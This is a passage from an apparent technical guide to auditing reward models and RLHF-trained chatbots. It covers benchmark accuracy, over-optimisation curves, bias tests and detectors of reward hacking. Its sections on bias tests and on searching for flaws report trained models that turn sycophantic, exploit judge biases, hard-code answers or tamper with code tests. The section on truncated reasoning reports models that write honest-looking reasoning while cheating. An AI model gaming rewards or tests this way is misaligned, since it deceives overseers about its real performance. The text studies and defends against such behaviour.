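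The offset does no harm in training because a chatbot's policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. This remains true when developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the chatbot as it was before this training. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become, averaged over the trained policy's responses. Under this penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. An offset multiplies the probabilities of all responses to a prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

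The canonical form for this case subtracts the prompt's mean score from each response's score. The table shows why an auditor needs it.

| Response | Intended score | Learned score | Intended, minus prompt mean | Learned, minus prompt mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Prompt 1, response B | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2, response A | 11 | 10 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
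| Prompt 2, response B | 10 | 11 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The correlation between the intended and learned rewards is 0.98 over all four raw scores, but −1 after subtracting each prompt's mean. For both prompts, the learned reward gives the worse response the higher score. The raw correlation is high only because both rewards give higher scores to the responses to prompt 2.

Pooling data across prompts can hide a bias. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction meant to stop reward models from scoring responses by their length. Pooled over all prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Within prompts, however, the four newest models scored longer responses lower after the correction, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before.

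EPIC and STARC distances ignore the scale of a reward model's scores, but scale matters when training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. Doubling every score then has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight β, so the trained policy moves further from that point.

Subtracting the mean is wrong for agents that act over many steps, because their actions affect which situations they face next. Suppose an agent first chooses which of the two prompts in the table to answer, for example by deciding which file to open. The difference of 10 between the prompts now matters most in the reward, and the learned reward gets it right, so an agent trained on it picks prompt 2 and earns an intended score of 10 out of a possible 11. The auditor then needs a canonical form for many steps, such as value-adjusted levelling, which keeps differences that the agent can act on.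 If the reward model gives one score to the agent's whole transcript, the auditor can treat the transcript as a single long response and subtract the mean for the opening task. But two transcripts may then differ by luck, such as a website being down during one of the runs.

### Accuracy on preference benchmarks

A preference benchmark measures a reward model's held-out accuracy on a shared set of prompts. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs each prompt with a response that should score higher and one that should score lower. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt can't affect the result, because the benchmark only compares responses to the same prompt.

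*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of which came from real chats and had not appeared in earlier tests. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns 25 per cent. These prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Another 102 prompts, such as one asking for a colour of the rainbow, have several correct answers. For these, the reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the gaps among the right answers.

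Reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 overall, 98.4 for staying on topic and 66.3 for following precise instructions. It still led the leaderboard when *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited it and four other models. Only about 5 points separated the top five. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses the benchmark as a test set, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) applies the idea to long research reports.

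Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in use. In one test, a chatbot wrote 16 responses to each prompt and the reward model chose one, a method called best-of-n. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

The link was much weaker when they trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models. Weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced chatbots of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different base model than the chatbot or were trained on prompts unlike the chatbot's. The researchers concluded that high accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

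*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had similarly found that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after training. Results from best-of-n and training probably differ because best-of-n only selects from what the chatbot already writes, while training changes what it writes.

### Why a small error does not bound the loss

According to Lamparth and colleagues, Fluri and others proved in 2025 that limiting a reward model's average error does not, in general, guarantee low regret. Researchers call this problem error-regret mismatch. Fluri and others also showed that remedies applied to the policy can fail.

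In a simple example, about half of a chatbot's responses to a prompt are good, with an intended score of 1, and about half are ordinary, with a score of 0. One response in 1,000 is flawed and should score −1. The learned reward is correct for every response except the flawed ones, which it scores 10. Its average error on the chatbot's own responses is 0.011, and it ranks 99.8 per cent of random pairs correctly. A test set of 500 pairs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no flawed response.

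The table gives the best policy under the learned reward for several penalties.

| Penalty β | Good responses | Ordinary responses | Flawed responses | Average intended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 52% | 47% | 0.3% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 56% | 34% | 10% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 92% | −0.87 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1 |

A penalty of 1 would give an average of 0.73 if the reward were accurate. But with the flawed reward, a penalty strong enough to keep the flawed response rare also prevents most of the improvement.

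No single penalty β is safe for every reward model with the same average error. Suppose a flawed response has starting probability p and the learned reward overrates it by A. The average error is only about pA, but the flawed response dominates the trained model's output when β is below roughly A/ln(1/p). A rarer flaw with the same average error therefore needs a larger penalty. If p is one in a million and A is 10,000, the average error is 0.01, but β has to exceed about 720. At that penalty, a difference of 1 between ordinary scores changes the responses' relative probabilities by about 0.1 per cent, so training achieves almost nothing.

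The argument depends on flaws being both rare and large. If the auditor knows that every relevant response has at least some minimum starting probability, a small enough average error limits the error on each response, and so the loss. Such a minimum is realistic for a short list of options but not for free text, where almost any particular response is extremely unlikely. Capping the scores also helps. If A can't exceed 10, a one-in-a-million flaw takes over only when β is below about 0.7, but the cap doesn't help with more common flaws.

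### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the loss from optimising against an imperfect reward model, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

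"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fits the gold score with simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score is d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β are fitted constants and β is not a penalty coefficient. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The paper chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and the formula correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

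Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, choosing responses by proxy score still raises the gold score on average, but by less than it raises the proxy score. If the gold scores and the noise are equally variable, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. The gold score would level off or decline only if the errors had some other pattern, such as being large for unusual responses.

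Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with the same held-out error hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Held-out error is therefore useful for comparing similar reward models trained on data from the same source, but it doesn't show where the gold score will peak.

Their penalty for leaving the starting policy only made training stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Divergence is also a poor warning sign for comparing different runs, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied responses. At similar divergences, a model with 2.8 billion parameters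 over-optimised severely, while a smaller and a larger model did not collapse immediately.

#### How far a given amount of data allows a policy to move

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. They model the intended scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so the best of m responses scores on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The data limit m because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no way to distinguish the rest. The divergence budget K also limits m. A policy can do no better than pick the best of about e^K responses, because always choosing the best of s has a divergence of up to log s. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

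The researchers tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model compared 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts, and the proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, the researchers found the largest gold-score gain that best-of-n could achieve. They measured gains from each prompt's mean, so per-prompt offsets in the scores could not distort the results.

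For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, where M is the number of comparisons. Log M explained 99.0 per cent and M itself 57.1 per cent. The test could not separate √log M from log M for this proxy, but it favoured √log M for the larger ones. Under either form, extra data raise the peak gain only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 per cent.

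The theory implies that developers should let the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. It does not specify the budget's size, which also depends on how much comparisons on one prompt reveal about responses to another. The experiments used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses, without training policies or using human judges.

An auditor without a gold model can't draw these curves, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a substitute. Researchers split the preference data in half, fit a reward model to each half, then train a policy on one model and track its score under both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to one half of the data, but not errors that come from the labellers.

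### Testing for known biases

An auditor can test a reward model for a particular bias by changing one feature of a response without changing whether the response is correct. Fein and colleagues did this with five reward models, four recent ones and an older one based on the DeBERTa network. They mostly used questions with known answers, in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense.

To test for length bias, they compared an incorrect answer with a short correct answer, about 171 words on average, and with a padded version of the same answer, about 477 words. A reward model that ignores length would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but chose it much more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data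 to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models scored incorrect answers higher when the answers were direct than when they began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding this phrase to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. Training a chatbot on such scores rewards it for sounding certain when it is wrong.

To test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model got right on its own and then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The models gave wrong suggestions the top score 24 to 63 per cent of the time and agreed with correct ones 60 to 99.6 per cent of the time. One model agreed with 99.6 per cent of correct suggestions but also with 58 per cent of wrong ones, so its agreement with correct users is weak evidence that it knows the answer.

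Two of the biases had not been reported in reward models before. Moving the correct answer within a list changed the results by 2 to 28 per cent. Scores also correlated with how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. The average correlation was about 0.1 in size, but for some language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4, so a reward model could give a chatbot higher scores because its style is familiar.

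#### Removing a bias after training

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove these biases without retraining the reward model. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents a response as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers averaged the points for responses with a feature, such as hedging, and separately averaged the points for matching responses without it. The direction from one average to the other represents that feature. They subtracted each response's component along this direction before the model computed its score.

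Removing the direction associated with each bias reduced the length and uncertainty biases in the tests, and the position bias for three of the models. The method also worked on data unlike the examples used to find the direction. When each reward model chose among 64 responses to new mathematics questions, removing the length direction cut the average size of the within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

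The fix can also remove useful information. The researchers measured the correlation between a model's preferred statement of confidence (low, medium or high) and whether it had picked the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing only half of the component avoided the drop, so an auditor has to tune the strength for each model. The method could not cleanly remove sycophancy because any reduction in agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

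Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1 per cent before the interventions and between 69.3 and 70.1 per cent after them. The researchers tested whether accuracy dropped by no more than 5 points, a margin they chose to match the spread among the leading models. This is lenient, because a model could fall from first place to fifth and still pass.

#### Bias scores can mislead too

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tests whether strong reward models also avoid stereotypes. Across 24 models, the RewardBench score correlated at 0.80 with accuracy on safety and morality questions that have labelled answers. Its correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion, but −0.37 for gender. Leading models preferred continuations that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but stereotypical ones about gender and profession.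 Averaging across the categories cancels these opposing preferences and gives a bias score near zero, so auditors should report each category separately.

They also found that the wording of a test can make a reward model appear to fail. One of the highest-scoring models chose the morally acceptable action in 39.4 per cent of pairs, worse than chance. When the prompt stated the task clearly, the model chose the acceptable action in 99.6 per cent of the same pairs. An auditor should therefore try a second wording before blaming a reward model for a low score.

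### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues trained a chatbot with 3 billion parameters on the leading reward model from the five-model audit. They subtracted a penalty for each 100 tokens (pieces of words) in a response. They tested three penalty strengths, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
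| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also made the chatbot more confident and less accurate. RLHF without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they were before training, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers call this reward bias substitution. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a test that used only those would have missed the damage.

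Tests of the reward model alone can miss the problem, as a simplified model shows. Suppose length and confidence follow bell curves across the starting policy's responses, both measured in standard deviations, and the penalty for leaving the starting policy has β = 1. Subtracting 1 from the score for each standard deviation of length shortens the average response by one standard deviation. It also changes average confidence by the negative of the correlation between length and confidence. Confidence therefore rises by half a standard deviation if longer responses tend to hedge more, with a correlation of −0.5, but doesn't change if the correlation is 0.

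The correlation that matters is the one in the starting policy's responses, which may differ from the one in the audit data. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that an audit can give the same result for very different outcomes. They keep the reward, the correction and the audit data fixed and change only the starting policy. In the four cases they construct, the correction:

- removes the bias and improves the chatbot
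- improves the chatbot but shifts another bias as well
- replaces one bias with another and doesn't improve the chatbot
- removes the bias but makes the chatbot worse

Every score that depends only on the audit data is identical in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the intended reward. These scores include benchmark accuracy and the EPIC and STARC distances measured on those data. EPIC's regret bound still holds because its factor K depends on how often the trained policies produce responses that are rare in the audit data.

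The paper also proves that the auditor can tell the four cases apart by measuring the intended reward and the other biases on responses from policies optimised with and without the correction. In practice, this requires a stand-in for the intended reward and a list of biases to track, and the bias that increases may not be on the list. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting policies. Of 30 published corrections, they found none reported with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without causing another. When they re-tested the direction-removal method from the five-model audit, which some of them had helped develop, it improved results for four of the five reward models.

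### Searching for flaws during training

The tests so far require knowing which bias to look for. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train one model, the Hacker, to find flaws in a fixed reward model and another, the Auditor, to detect responses that exploit them. The Hacker learns to write responses that earn high scores without being detected. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal representation of a response and estimates the probability that the response is genuinely good. It learns from responses people preferred and from Hacker responses that score unusually high but have internal representations unlike those of the preferred responses.

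The researchers then train a new chatbot, multiplying each reward by the Auditor's probability raised to a power that sets how strict the filter is. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. Higher is better for helpfulness and working code, and lower is better for the rest. Cheating on code means hard-coding answers or tampering with the tests.

| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Response length (tokens) | Cheating on code (%) | Working code (%) |
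|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Filtered by the Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The filter kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness and removed most of the added sycophancy, but cheating on code was still almost five times as common as before training. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses also reduced every bias compared with ordinary RLHF, which suggests that the search for flaws is useful even without the filter. A Hacker trained only to cheat on code also became 22.5 per cent more sycophantic, so an auditor who finds one kind of exploit has a reason to test for others.

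The filter multiplies each score by a probability, which makes sense only if the score is positive. If a flawed response scores −2 and the Auditor gives it a probability of 0, its reward rises to 0, ahead of a genuine response that scores −1. Adding 10 to both scores would reverse their order, even though a constant offset means nothing in the original reward. Users of this method should therefore check where the reward model's scores lie for each prompt.

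#### Judges that score by rubric

Some developers replace the reward model with a language model that grades responses against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. These judges also have biases, and in a real training run it is rarely clear which ones the chatbot is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge so they could see when the chatbot exploited it. The chatbot's reward was the judge's ordinary score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, a fixed layout or praise of its own answer. The researchers tracked the ordinary score separately.

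A chatbot with 4 billion parameters was trained on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with one bias in each run. In six of the eight runs, it learned to exploit the bias, and the ordinary score levelled off or fell while the total kept rising. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478 of training.

Exploitation began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good responses. This tendency was measured over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. On the instruction task, a bonus for particular words had a ratio of 1.09, and the chatbot began exploiting it at step 116. The layout bonus had a ratio of 0.86 and was exploited from step 301, and the self-praise bonus had a ratio of 0.53 and was exploited from step 478. The health task showed the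 same order in its three runs. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests that an auditor could use early responses to guess which biases a chatbot will exploit first. It also means that a short trial run can miss a bias that the chatbot will exploit in the full run.

The damage was clearest in tests of the task itself. The chatbot trained on the instruction task without a bias scored 33.3 on a separate instruction benchmark, while the one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which another language model compares responses, the order reversed. The chatbot trained without the bias scored 8.5 and the one trained to praise itself scored 10.5, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have chosen the wrong chatbot. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same habits.

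## Checking the trained policy itself

A good reward model can still produce a bad chatbot, so auditors also examine the trained policy. Its behaviour is only partial evidence of its objective, because it shows which actions the policy takes in the states it visits, but not what it would do elsewhere or how it ranks the actions it rejects. Like demonstrations, a policy's behaviour fits many rewards. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) point out in *Value Alignment Verification* that these include a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

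### Errors of the train-and-watch method

The usual check is to train a policy on the learned reward and observe its behavior. Gleave and colleagues describe how this check can reject a good reward or accept a bad one.

Even with a sound reward, the trained policy fails the check if training fails, as when the can robot ends up always waiting. To find out whether the reward or the training is at fault, the auditor can use the learned reward to score both the robot and a well-behaved reference policy, such as a human operator's. Suppose the operator uses search-and-recharge. Under the sound reward, the operator scores higher than the robot that always waits, so training failed to find the better policy. Under the flawed reward that leaves out the rescue, a robot that always searches scores higher than the operator, so more training will not help.

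Testing the trained policy does not reveal a reward error if the test never reaches the states where the error affects the agent's behavior. In an example by Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach A, B or C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward is highest for A, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least. With intended rewards of 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, the regret is 0 while A is available and 5 afterwards.

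Test runs with A available would never expose this error, so the auditor would have to block A and retrain. Retraining can expose errors even in the same environment. In the maze, two rewards learned from demonstrations failed when used to train new policies.

Detecting failures that are possible but rare in testing takes many episodes. If 300 episodes contain no failure, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. Both limits apply only to conditions like those in the test.

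### Ranking actions state by state

An auditor can learn more from each state by checking how the policy ranks all the available actions. The intended ranking orders actions by their advantage under the intended reward. Advantages measured against the optimal policy show how much return the agent loses by taking an action once and acting optimally from then on. Potential shaping does not change advantages, so the auditor does not need to convert rewards to a canonical form before comparing rankings.

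The table compares the intended advantages for the can robot with the action values of a policy trained on the flawed reward.

| Battery | Action | Advantage under the intended reward | Value under the flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 0 | 20 |
| High | Wait | −0.38 | 19 |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | 18 |
| Low | Wait | −0.24 | 19 |
| Low | Search | −3 | 20 |

The simplest measure is the share of action pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. Here it is 3 out of 4, because the policy ranks the one pair at high battery correctly and reverses all three pairs at low battery. A rank correlation, calculated like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is 1 at high battery and −1 at low battery.

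Both measures give every reversal equal weight. If one policy's only mistake is ranking waiting above recharging on a low battery, and another's only mistake is ranking searching above waiting, each has reversed one pair in four. Weighting each reversal by the difference in advantage gives 0.24 for the first policy and 2.76 for the second.

The second policy still behaves perfectly because it ranks recharging first. Its mistake starts to matter if the charger breaks, since the robot would then search on a low battery and need rescuing. The example with A, B and C follows the same pattern. The ranking test reveals the mistake while the charger still works.

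The auditor should therefore report reversals separately from the loss caused by actions the policy actually takes. That loss, summed over states and weighted by the policy's discounted visits to each, equals the policy's regret. For example, a robot that starts on a high battery and always searches makes about 3.1 discounted visits to the low-battery state and loses 3 on each, for a regret of 9.3.

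#### What the ranking test needs

The hardest part is estimating the action values. Estimating them for the best policy means solving the task under the intended reward, which may be as hard as the original training problem. With a simulator, the auditor can instead estimate them for the audited policy by starting from a state, taking one action, letting the policy continue, and averaging the intended returns over many runs. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, detecting a difference of 1 between two actions at two standard errors takes about 800 runs of each. Without a simulator, the auditor has to use logged data, and the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

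Letting the audited policy continue after the tested action can also hide mistakes. For the robot that always waits, searching once on a high battery and then waiting returns 11, compared with 10 for waiting throughout, so the test finds that error. On a low battery, recharging returns 9 and waiting returns 10, so waiting looks correct. Recharging is better only if the robot searches afterwards, which this policy never does.

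The auditor also needs a set of states, including ones the policy visits, to measure its present regret, and ones it avoids, to see what could happen after a change. The auditor can save effort by focusing on critical states, where the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all actions by more than a chosen threshold. For the can robot, this difference is 0.19 on a high battery and 1.08 on a low one, so a threshold of 0.5 selects only the low battery. A suitable threshold depends on the scale of the rewards, and many critical states may test the same thing.

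An auditor can also check how the policy ranks actions. A deterministic policy shows only its first choice, so the auditor needs its internal action values to see the rest. A stochastic policy that chooses higher-valued actions more often reveals more of the ranking. If its probabilities are proportional to e^(value/5), learned values of 10, 0 and 5 for actions A, B and C give probabilities of 67, 9 and 24 per cent, so the preference for C over B is visible even though A is the most likely choice.

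For a chatbot, the auditor should divide each response's probability after training by its probability before, since common phrases were already likely. If training raised one response from 2 to 6 per cent and another from 10 to 15 per cent, it favoured the first, whose probability tripled, even though the second is still more likely. Under the KL penalty described earlier, if training reached the best policy, the logarithm of each ratio is the response's score divided by β, minus an offset for the prompt.

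Brown and colleagues prove that no finite test can certify a policy if the auditor can only sample its actions, even in environments with finitely many states and actions. A policy that takes a disastrous action 1 per cent of the time in some state has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it in 100 samples from that state. In a small environment, an auditor who knows the policy's exact action probabilities can certify it by checking that every action with a nonzero probability is optimal.

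If nobody has written down the intended reward, people can rank the actions in each state instead. The auditor can count reversals from these rankings, but to weight them should also ask how serious each mistake would be. Small differences between actions are unreliable, whether they come from people or fitted value functions, so the auditor should count those pairs as ties.

### Value alignment verification

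Because testing an agent in every state takes a lot of time, Brown and colleagues looked for the smallest set of questions that certifies it, and they compare this to a driving test. They call a policy value aligned if it is optimal under the human's reward from every state, and approximately aligned if its value is never more than a chosen amount, ε, below optimal. A good test is short, rarely passes a misaligned agent and rarely fails an aligned one.

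Short tests with a guarantee require two assumptions. The agent must act optimally for some reward of its own, so that its answers predict its behaviour in states outside the test. Its reward and the human's must also be weighted sums of the same known features. For the can robot, the features could be cans collected and rescues needed, with intended weights of 1 and −3.

The human first finds the best policy under the intended reward. For each state, the human takes an optimal action a and a worse action b, and computes the expected discounted feature totals, Φ, that follow each one if the agent then acts optimally. An agent with weights w′ agrees with the human on this pair if

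w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

An agent that satisfies every such inequality is certain to be aligned, but an aligned agent may not satisfy them all. If the human is indifferent between two best actions, an agent that prefers one of them would behave well but could fail this test.

Most of the inequalities are usually redundant, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, removes them. The can robot has three inequalities. On a high battery, searching collects 0.38 more cans in total than waiting, so the weight on cans must be positive. On a low battery, recharging collects 0.24 more cans than waiting, which gives the same condition. Recharging and searching on a low battery lead to the same number of cans, but searching needs one more rescue, so the weight on rescues must be negative. It is therefore enough to ask whether the robot prefers more cans and whether it prefers fewer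 rescues.

The certificate establishes that the policy is optimal in one environment, but not that the learned reward ranks all policies correctly. A robot that gives a rescue a weight of −0.1 passes both checks and behaves optimally. But if the charger breaks, it will search on a low battery, earning an intended return of about 1 instead of the 10 it would get by waiting.

The number of questions an auditor needs depends on what the agent can answer. With k features, the auditor can recover the agent's reward weights by asking for its reward in at most k states. If the agent can give only its state and action values, the auditor needs at most k(d + 1) questions, where d is the largest number of states that can follow an action. With 10 features and up to 4 next states, that is 50 questions. The auditor can also ask for preferences between trajectories, and the number needed grows only logarithmically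 with the required precision. But the method can fail on a shaped reward, because the shaping potential need not be a weighted sum of the shared features.

In simulated grids, tests based on weights or on trajectory preferences were perfectly accurate. Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing the states in which to ask the agent for its action. The best method used states along a few informative trajectories. It was nearly always right and needed fewer questions than testing all the critical states.

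The next experiments did not assume that the human can write the reward down. In a driving simulator, a program with a hidden reward stood in for the human and answered preference questions, and another program turned the answers into a test. The best tests were 100 per cent accurate, and one of them used only 6 of the 100 answered questions. A pilot with real human preferences reached 72 per cent. Accuracy with the simulated human is therefore weak evidence of how well the method handles real, inconsistent answers.

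#### Certifying an agent for many environments

Brown and colleagues also prove that testing an agent in two specially built environments can certify it for every environment with the same states and the same reward for each state. In each test environment, the agent can either stay in its current state forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst one.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a given state has a reward of 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. To keep the loss below 1, out of a maximum possible return of 10, the agent's scaled reward must be within 0.05 of the human's. An aligned agent stays put in a first environment that offers a 45 per cent chance of reaching the best state, and gambles in a second that offers a 55 per cent chance. If states A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, this test catches an agent with a hidden preference for C over B, because in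 B it would take even the 45 per cent gamble.

The count of two environments is a little misleading, because the auditor needs the agent's whole policy in each one, or about 2,000 choices if there are 1,000 states. The auditor must also be able to build environments with arbitrary transitions, which is realistic in a simulator but rarely elsewhere.

### Varying what should not matter

The assumptions behind value alignment verification do not hold for a chatbot, because nobody can list its features and weights. A more practical approach is to look for signs that a policy is exploiting its evaluator. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) change features that shouldn't matter and measure how the score responds.

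One test for a chatbot's response uses five versions with a different format, for example with paragraphs turned into bullet points, and five with different wording but the same format. The test statistic is the average score drop from changing the format, divided by the sum of the average drops from changing the format and changing the wording. The test flags a response when this ratio exceeds about 0.6. For an agent in a simulator, the equivalent is to change the physics slightly. If a high reward disappears, the agent was probably exploiting a bug.

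In one example, a judge scored a good summary 8.1 out of 10 and human raters gave it 7.9. Its format drop was 0.08 and its content drop was 0.15, so the statistic was 0.08/(0.08 + 0.15), or 0.35. The judge scored another response 8.2, but people gave it 5.1. Its format drop was 0.31, and rewording it raised its score by 0.12, which is a content drop of −0.12. The statistic was then 0.31/(0.31 − 0.12), or 1.63, although it is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. If the format drop had been 0.10, the denominator would have been negative and the response would have passed. Negative drops therefore need separate treatment.

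The rewordings must also preserve meaning, as judged by automatic checks. A response that is good because of what it says should keep its score when rephrased, so its content drop could be close to zero, leaving a ratio of two small, noisy numbers.

#### What the accuracy figures measure

The reinforcement-learning data cover 15 environments and 5 training algorithms. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3 per cent of them. Akter and colleagues report that 78.4 per cent of flagged episodes contained hacking (precision) and that 81.7 per cent of hacking episodes were flagged (recall).

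However, these figures come from six detectors working together and, as the appendix describes them, none changes the physics. For instance, two compare the reward with the true objective, and another looks for impossible scores. The results therefore provide little evidence about the stress test itself. An auditor who has the true objective could also measure regret directly.

Precision also depends on how common hacking is. The reported figures imply that about 6 per cent of episodes without hacking raise a false alarm. If 2 per cent of episodes involved hacking, about four out of five alarms would be false.

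For language models, Akter and colleagues used 1,200 human-labelled cases from four tasks, with GPT-4 or a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. They report an overall precision of 74.2 per cent and a recall of 78.6 per cent. These are identical to the figures for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. An ablation on the same cases gives 71.7 and 75.2 per cent, which is much closer to the average of the eight.

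Here too, the detector combines the stress test with other signals, including the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. Removing the stress test lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694. Using response length alone gave an F1 of 0.534. The combined detector typically raised an alarm three training checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

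The stress test is weakest against exploits that survive reformatting. It caught 14 per cent of confident false claims, 12 per cent of sycophantic answers and 18 per cent of invented citations, while the correlation signal caught about 70 per cent of each. An auditor who uses only the stress test would therefore miss most of the sycophancy that earlier tests found in reward models. The experiments kept the judge fixed, so they don't show how the method works when developers update the judge during training.

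### Cutting the reasoning short

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can read it for signs of cheating. But a model may exploit a flaw while writing reasoning that looks honest. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that exploiting a flaw is usually easier than doing the task, so a cheating model should be able to get its reward after only a little reasoning.

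The TRACE test cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces an answer each time and records the average reward. The model's score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of reasoning used. For example, an honest model that earned 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its reasoning would score 0.34. A cheating model that earned 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1 at the same points would score 0.94.

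The threshold is the average score of the model before reinforcement learning, on the assumption that this earlier model was not cheating. The test uses only the training reward, so the auditor needs neither the intended reward nor labelled examples of cheating.

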